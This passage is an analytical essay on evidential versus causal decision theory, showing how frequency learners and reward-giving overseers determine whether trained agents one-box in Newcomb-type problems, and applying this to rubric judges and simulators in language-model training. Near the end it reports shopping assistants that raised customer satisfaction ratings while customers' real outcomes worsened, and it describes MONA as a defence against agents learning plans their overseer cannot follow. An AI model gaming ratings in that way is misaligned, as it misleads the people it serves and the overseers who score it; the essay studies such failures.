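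The objection about populations is harder to dismiss. The blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* reports that Ahmed developed his reply in a later book, where he holds that a choice has a foreseeably better return only if the agent can foresee this from its evidence at the time. Once Mary knows that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox bet and $1 from the Yankees bet. On this view, we should compare her only with people who heard the same message, and among them the Red Sox backers do better. The post objects that this test only checks whether a decision rule agrees with EDT.

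### Boxes the agent can see into

Arntzenius describes a similar reversal in Newcomb's problem. Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes hold before anyone carries out her instruction. With prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right nine times in ten, EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2 when she types. After she sees the contents, it values two-boxing at $1 more than one-boxing, whatever she sees. Arntzenius assumes that she is no longer quite certain what she typed. He considers it a defect in EDT that she can foresee this change of preference.

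In the transparent version of the problem, the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time.

A learner with separate averages for full and empty boxes soon finds that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 when the box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing when it is empty. It takes both in either case, as EDT and CDT recommend. The predictor expects this, so the learner sees a full box in only one round in a hundred and earns an average of

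0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

By the same method, which *Functional Decision Theory* uses, an agent that takes one box when it sees the million and both when it doesn't earns

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Even a learner that starts with the more profitable habit will lose it. Suppose it takes one box when the box is full, explores with ε = 0.1, and faces a predictor that anticipates exploratory moves with the same 99 per cent accuracy. About once in 1,000 rounds, it will see a full box and take both boxes. Two-boxing after a full box always pays $1,001,000, so the learner's average for it stays at that amount. After one such round, its greedy action on seeing a full box becomes two-boxing, and its income drops from about $892,000 a round to about $109,000.

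A learner that didn't distinguish full boxes from empty ones would have the same record as in the standard problem. It would average $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so it would take one box. It would earn only $10 a round less than the best policy, because in one round in a hundred it would leave the $1,000 next to an empty box.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. An agent that follows EDT pays, because it knows it would take both boxes after looking and one box otherwise. A learner with separate averages does the same if it also keeps averages for the earlier choice of whether to pay. It averages $11,000 a round when it looks and $989,999 when it doesn't, so it learns to pay. In Wells's case with the light, an evidential agent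 likewise paid $2,000 to choose without looking.

Arntzenius calls people "insane" if they see the million and still leave the $1,000, and he says their ending up rich is no reason to copy them. Greene thinks these people may be asking which decision theory does best, instead of which act does. In an experiment that varies the theory and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend one-boxing do better, whether or not the agent can see into the boxes. A learner that scores whole policies runs the same experiment by varying its own policy.

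If the predictor is perfect, the agent never takes both boxes after seeing a full one, so exploration can't correct its estimate of how good that would be. Demski points out in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that a designer can therefore build in either choice. His agents rely on a betting market, so the designer can make a rich trader believe that taking both boxes after seeing a full one would be catastrophic, or that it would be wonderful.

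For a frequency learner, the starting value plays the same role. If it is zero, the learner discovers that one-boxing after seeing a full box pays $1,000,000, comes to prefer it, and continues to see full boxes in most rounds. If it is $2,000,000, the learner prefers two-boxing and sees a full box only in rounds when an exploratory draw is about to make it one-box, so the high starting value keeps its earnings low. EDT doesn't determine the choice in this case either, because the expected reward conditional on an impossible combination is undefined.

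Demski suggests that an agent could find the missing data. It could work out what it would do on seeing a full box, and notice that the box is empty in exactly those rounds when it would take both boxes. He had not turned this idea into a working algorithm when he wrote the post.

### A letter that arrives only on certain conditions

In XOR Blackmail, the puzzle that first made Demski doubt his argument, a letter demanding $1,000 arrives only if exactly one of two things is true: disaster has struck, or the learner will pay. Some rounds therefore give the learner no choice at all. Over 100 typical rounds, one of them with a $1,000,000 disaster, the two possible habits lead to these losses:

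| Habit | Rounds with a letter | Loss in each | Rounds without a letter | Loss in each | Average loss over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1 | $1,000,000 | 99 | $0 | $10,000 |

The learner pays because it compares only the rounds in which it gets a letter. If it habitually pays, its disasters happen in rounds without a letter, where it takes no action that it could link to the loss. If it linked its losses in every round to its habit of paying or refusing, refusing would do better by $990.

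Comparing habits is better but much slower. A learner would need about 81,000 rounds of each habit before the $990 gap was twice its standard error, whereas one letter of each kind is enough to make paying look right.

*Functional Decision Theory*, where the disaster is a termite infestation, argues that refusing to pay is rational. An EDT agent pays, and the defences that helped in the smoking lesion do not help here. She pays even with perfect self-knowledge, so noticing an urge does not change her decision, and she still prefers to pay when she already knows that she will. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot remove the termites. An agent following the paper's own theory refuses because a different decision would change only whether the letter came.

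The puzzle's original version, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), involves larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can perfectly predict the agent's actions asks for $100 million. If the researcher followed the same rule for sending letters after every such rumour, an agent that always paid would lose $100.2 million per rumour on average, and one that always refused would lose $0.6 million. EDT still recommends paying, because an agent that receives the letter and refuses loses $150 million.

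David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning it recommends actions for the good news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail supports this charge, but they prefer a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds in a cell. In each, a light flashes red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red. His captors then erase his memory, and he knows that he will decide the same way each time he sees red.

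Paying cannot affect the coin, but it adds uninformative red flashes, so red becomes weaker evidence of tails. Over 200 abductions, half of them with tails, John sees 200 red flashes if he never pays, and 180 of them occur in abductions that end in torture. If he always pays, he sees 218, and 189 of them do. A learner that recorded every red flash separately would find a torture rate of 90 per cent after refusing and 86.7 per cent after paying. It would pay as long as avoiding torture was worth more than about $30 to it. Paying every time would cost $218 over the 200 abductions, and 100 of them would still end in torture.

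This result depends on what counts as one entry. If each abduction in which the light flashed red at least once counts as a single entry, there are 118 entries under either habit, and 99 of them end in torture, so paying has no apparent benefit. Philosophers disagree similarly about what someone in John's position should believe. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that, on a view they call the Relevance Limiting Thesis, paying would not lower his probability of torture.

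### A benefit recorded under another observation

Even an ordinary coin toss can divide the record harmfully if someone else is trying to guess the result. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a player sees a fair coin land and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has also predicted the player's strategy, that is, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. The player's payoffs are:

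| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, announces Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, announces Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, announces Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, announces Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is better. If the player also announces Up after tails, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, so the player averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. If the player announces Down after tails, the demon always guesses correctly, and the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 overall.

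After tails, EDT compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. A learner that kept separate averages for heads and tails would also choose Down if the demon foresaw its exploratory moves. A policy of announcing Down after tails loses it 180 points whenever the coin lands heads, but the learner records that loss in its averages for heads. A learner that ignored the coin would compare 127 for Up with 11 for Down and always announce Up.

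Ignoring an observation isn't a safe rule either. If the prize of 400 were 40, always announcing Up would average 37, and the player who follows EDT would still average 42. Weatherson shows that the two strategies have the same average at a prize of 60, although the size of the prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails. He concludes that supporters of EDT cannot appeal to wealth to defend it, but he does not offer the game as an argument against EDT.

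Causal theorists disagree about what to do after tails, because the better announcement depends on which strategy the demon predicted. Up is better by 12 if the demon predicted Up, and Down is better by 4 if it predicted Down. The version of CDT that Weatherson uses for comparison recommends Up, while Arntzenius's version gives the same recommendation as EDT.

Ahmed objected that comparing the agents' winnings in Wells's case was unfair, because the evidential and causal agents knew different things about their own later choices. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. In Weatherson's own game, every player announces Up after heads and knows this in advance, so the players have the same beliefs when the coin lands tails.

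### Three ways to sort the results

*Why ain'cha rich?* traces these disputes to a disagreement about which agents face the same choice. Ahmed groups agents by the information they have when they choose. The post groups them by the facts they cannot control, such as the contents of the opaque box. Supporters of functional decision theory group them by the type of problem, so someone who sees a full transparent box belongs with someone who sees an empty one.

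A designer could have a learner sort its record in any of these ways. To sort by facts outside its control, the learner would need to find out those facts after each round. It would then compare the actions within each group and weight the groups by how often they occur. The results, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time about the boxes, are:

| Results sorted by | Opaque box | Transparent box, seen full | Baseball bets |
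|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner observed before acting | One-box | Two-box | Red Sox |
| Facts outside its control | Two-box | Two-box | Yankees |
| Type of problem only | One-box | One-box | Yankees |

The first row matches EDT throughout. The post argues that nobody can justify any of these groupings without already assuming the decision theory it favours, so comparisons of wealth cannot settle which theory is right. The learner's record can't settle it either, since the designer chooses how to sort the results before the learner receives any reward. Anyone who cites a learner's one-boxing as a success for EDT must also count its lost bets on the Red Sox and its payments to the blackmailer against EDT, because the same averages produce them.

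## Where the reward figure comes from

In every calculation so far, the learner has recorded the money it collected. Oesterheld's 2018 convergence proof requires this, because a learner that can't see its payoff has to rely on someone's estimate. Whoever makes the estimate must decide whether the action counts as evidence about the opaque box, and EDT and CDT disagree about that.

### An agent with an overseer

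In his 2019 paper, Oesterheld studies approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to score highest. The overseer may be a person or a program attached to the agent. Oesterheld intends this as a model of reinforcement learning, with the overseer representing the reward function.

The agent takes an action A. The history of the world, H, includes whatever influenced the agent beforehand and whatever its action later affects. The overseer sees the action, makes an observation O of some part of H, and gives a reward R. She knows everything the agent knows, and she may also have private information about how to calculate the reward, for instance if some of her values are hard to express in a form the agent can use.

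The reward is an estimate of U(H), the utility that the designer assigns to the world's history. An overseer could instead reward an action for its own sake, but Oesterheld sets this aside because designers usually care about results, such as whether a car arrived on time. Leaving out the private information, the two scoring rules are

evidential overseer: R = E[U | a, o]

causal overseer: R = E[U | do(a), o].

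A causal decision theorist who scores an agent's choices agrees, once the agent has acted, that the first rule gives the more accurate estimate of the utility achieved. But the agent will use her scores to decide what to do, so scoring by that rule may train it to choose as EDT recommends. Oesterheld thinks she might prefer the second rule, even though she would be awarding figures she doesn't believe, since her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly.

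### When the overseer sees the money

Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever action the agent takes. In the first of Oesterheld's two cases, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. If she sees $1,000,000, she awards 1,000,000 under either rule, because the action tells her nothing more about the utility:

E[U | a, o] = E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | o].

The agent's own decision theory then settles the choice, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

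A frequency learner is then in the situation described in the earlier sections. If the predictor reads the action, a causal overseer who passes on the true payoffs therefore trains the learner to one-box, even though she thinks one-boxing is a mistake.

### When the overseer sees only the action

In the second case, nobody observes the payoff. Oesterheld imagines that someone covertly invests the money in increasing the agent's utility. He also mentions agents whose decisions correlate with those of agents in distant parts of the world, whose actions the overseer can't check.

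An evidential overseer who knows the predictor's accuracy awards the usual evidential values, 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty awards 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

Here the agent's choice depends only on the overseer's decision theory, not on its own. The score depends on the action and not on what the box holds, so conditioning on the action and setting it from outside give the same expected score. A causal agent with an evidential overseer takes one box because doing so causes a score of 900,000. Oesterheld proves the result for each combination of theories, and he credits the researcher Paul Christiano with noticing earlier that the overseer's theory determines the choice here.

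Oesterheld assumes an agent that already has a model of the world and follows one of the two theories, and he leaves out the learning process. Applying his cases to a frequency learner therefore requires a small inference, because the learner just averages the scores it receives. The last column below gives the result when the predictor reads the action and the scores stay fixed.

| What the overseer sees | Overseer's rule | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Frequency learner |
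|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Only the action | Evidential | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Only the action | Causal | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |

In the last row, the learner gets a reward of 500,000 every time it one-boxes and 501,000 every time it two-boxes. After trying each action once, it favours two-boxing from then on. The learning rule, boxes and predictor are the same as in the first row. Always two-boxing brings in $101,000 a round on average, while always one-boxing would bring in $900,000, but the learner's recorded rewards don't reflect this loss. Its averages still equal the expected reward given each action, consistent with the convergence proof, but the reward no longer accurately measures the utility that followed.

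### What the overseer believes

The scores also depend on the overseer's beliefs. An evidential overseer who thought the predictor was no better than a coin toss would award 500,000 and 501,000, the same scores as the causal overseer above. The learner could not discover the error, because it never receives the payoffs.

An error of this kind can be profitable. Suppose the predictor reads the policy and fills the box with probability p, but an evidential overseer still awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 then favours one-boxing and earns $900,100 a round. The score for two-boxing is much too low, since an exploratory two-boxing yields $901,000 on average. A learner that updated its averages from the actual payouts would switch to two-boxing and end up with $100,900 a round.

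A causal overseer can also train a one-boxer by accident if she revises her beliefs as the learner changes. Against the action-reading predictor, the box is full with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the learner's probability of one-boxing. Suppose the overseer always knows this probability and bases her scores on it. The learner plays 1,000 rounds with p = 0.9 and another 1,000 with p = 0.1. She awards 820,000 for one-boxing and 821,000 for two-boxing in the first block, then 180,000 and 181,000 in the second. Two-boxing scores higher in both blocks, but most of the one-boxing happened in the first, so the learner's pooled averages are 756,000 for one-boxing and 245,000 for two-boxing. A policy-reading predictor produced the same reversal, but here the overseer's changing estimate causes it. She could prevent it by keeping her estimate fixed or by giving the learner a score for both actions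 in every round.

### A faint clue about the box

Oesterheld describes his two cases as extremes and expects that real overseers may base rewards on both the action and the world. Even a little information about the world can keep a causal overseer's rewards from leading the agent to choose causally.

Suppose she starts out thinking that the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and then sees a clue to its contents that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the clue points to a full box, she awards 800,000 for one-boxing and 801,000 for two-boxing. If it points to an empty one, she awards 200,000 and 201,000. The learner doesn't see the clue and averages over both kinds of round. Since the box is usually full when it one-boxes, the clue points to a full box in 74 per cent of those rounds, but in only 26 per cent of the rounds in which it two-boxes. The averages are therefore

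one-boxing: 0.74 × 800,000 + 0.26 × 200,000 = 644,000

two-boxing: 0.26 × 801,000 + 0.74 × 201,000 = 357,000.

If the clue is right with probability q, one-boxing leads by 0.8 · (2q − 1)² · M − K. With the standard payoffs, a clue that is right 52 per cent of the time is enough to make the learner one-box, but with the 10-and-5 payoffs it would have to be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Oesterheld advises designers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer to make sure that she awards the score before she observes anything new about the world. If she looks at both the world and the action, her decision theory and the agent's need to agree. He warns that scoring before the results are known makes the reward less accurate and may slow down learning. In the box example the agent learns very fast, because fixed scores have no random variation, but the result is only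 as good as the overseer's estimate.

### Models trained to predict utility

The overseer can also be a trained model. The online post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of actions, states and rewards. The program uses this model to predict the total future reward for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The post classifies this agent as an evidential decision theorist.

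Oesterheld largely agreed in a comment on the post. If we ignore the complications of long sequences, a model trained to predict utility from observed actions gives E[U | a], and a procedure that picks the action with the highest prediction seems to be an EDT agent. He regards this as essentially the evidential overseer who scores actions without seeing results. If the training data came from Newcomb's problem with an accurate action-reading predictor, the procedure would take one box.

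He has reservations about where the predictions come from. An action that never occurs in the data can receive an absurd prediction that nothing corrects, as in the choice between 5 and 10. The usual remedy is to randomise actions during training, but he notes that in Newcomb-like problems this tends to produce behaviour closer to CDT, for the reasons Bell and colleagues give.

Data from better-informed agents cause a different problem. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the training data come from an expert who knows where it is and always opens the right one. The model learns to predict a win after either choice. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is and trusts this prediction wins only half the time. Oesterheld compares this to someone who notices that healthy people don't go to the doctor, and so stays home to have evidence of being healthy.

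He would repair the prediction by making the choice independent of the hidden fact x, here the location of the prize, and leaving everything else as it was:

P′(x, u | a) = P(x) · P(u | a, x).

This gives each door a one-half chance of winning. It requires knowing what happens when someone opens the wrong door. The expert never opens the wrong door, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

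Setting the action with "do" in a causal model of the expert's data gives the same answer. A DeepMind paper discussed in the post uses this method, and the post concludes that it can produce CDT agents, but Oesterheld isn't convinced. EDT gives the same recommendation to an agent that actually chooses without knowing x, once the agent uses probabilities that fit its own situation. The frequency learner that smoked did so for a similar reason, and it had no causal model.

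### Rewards in current training

Developers now train language models largely by scoring the responses the models generate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scores based on human feedback, automatic checks of mathematics and code, and rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights.

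Human feedback and rubric scores mostly resemble the case in which the overseer sees only the action. The judge sees an answer but usually not what happens to someone who relies on it. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), existing AI judges often evaluate responses "by reading them alone". If such a judge scored answers to a real Newcomb-like problem, its view of the problem would shape what the model learned.

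The causal overseer could still have a strong influence despite her small margin. The training algorithm that Plesner and colleagues use standardises the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. If half of a group one-boxes, scores of 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing become −1 and +1, while scores of 900,000 and 101,000 become +1 and −1. The gap of 1,000 therefore pushes the model towards two-boxing as strongly as the gap of 799,000 pushes it towards one-boxing.

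Automatic checks are harder to classify. A program that runs a model's code checks only the response, but if the designer only wants the code to pass the tests, the result reveals the utility completely. If the designer cares about what the code will do for its users later, the result only estimates the utility. A reward equal to the profit in a trading account is clearly the kind given by an overseer who sees the money.

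Simulated results fall in between. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings given straight after the conversation, which reflect what the customer expects from a purchase. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' real utility fell below zero. They propose having another model simulate how the purchase turns out before the rating is given. If the simulation leaves out what the assistant said, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

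In Newcomb's problem, the design of such a simulator would determine the scores, as the overseer's decision theory does when an overseer assigns them. On average, a simulator that filled the box half the time, regardless of the choice, would give the same scores as the causal overseer, while one that matched the contents to the choice nine times in ten would give the same scores as the evidential overseer.

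Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, arrange rewards along a similar scale. To stop agents from learning harmful plans that an overseer doesn't understand, their method rewards each step of a task according to the overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. At one end, the overseer only predicts how things will go. Further along, she watches simulated outcomes, and at the far end she waits for the real outcome, which reproduces ordinary reinforcement learning. They advise against using observed consequences, for safety reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem. By Oesterheld's argument, following this advice would also leave the choice of decision theory to the overseer.

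The experiment with Kimi K2.6 is closer to the case of observed money, because the experimenters calculated each answer's points from the other 15 answers. An evidential judge who read only one answer and assumed the other copy would give the same one would have awarded 1 point for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The same training algorithm would then have favoured cooperation.

When the judge is a language model, its preference among decision theories might matter in the same way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing, in 100 out of 100 samples. A judge that scored by this theory would train a model to one-box even if that model never saw a payoff, though a judge may say it prefers one theory and score by another.
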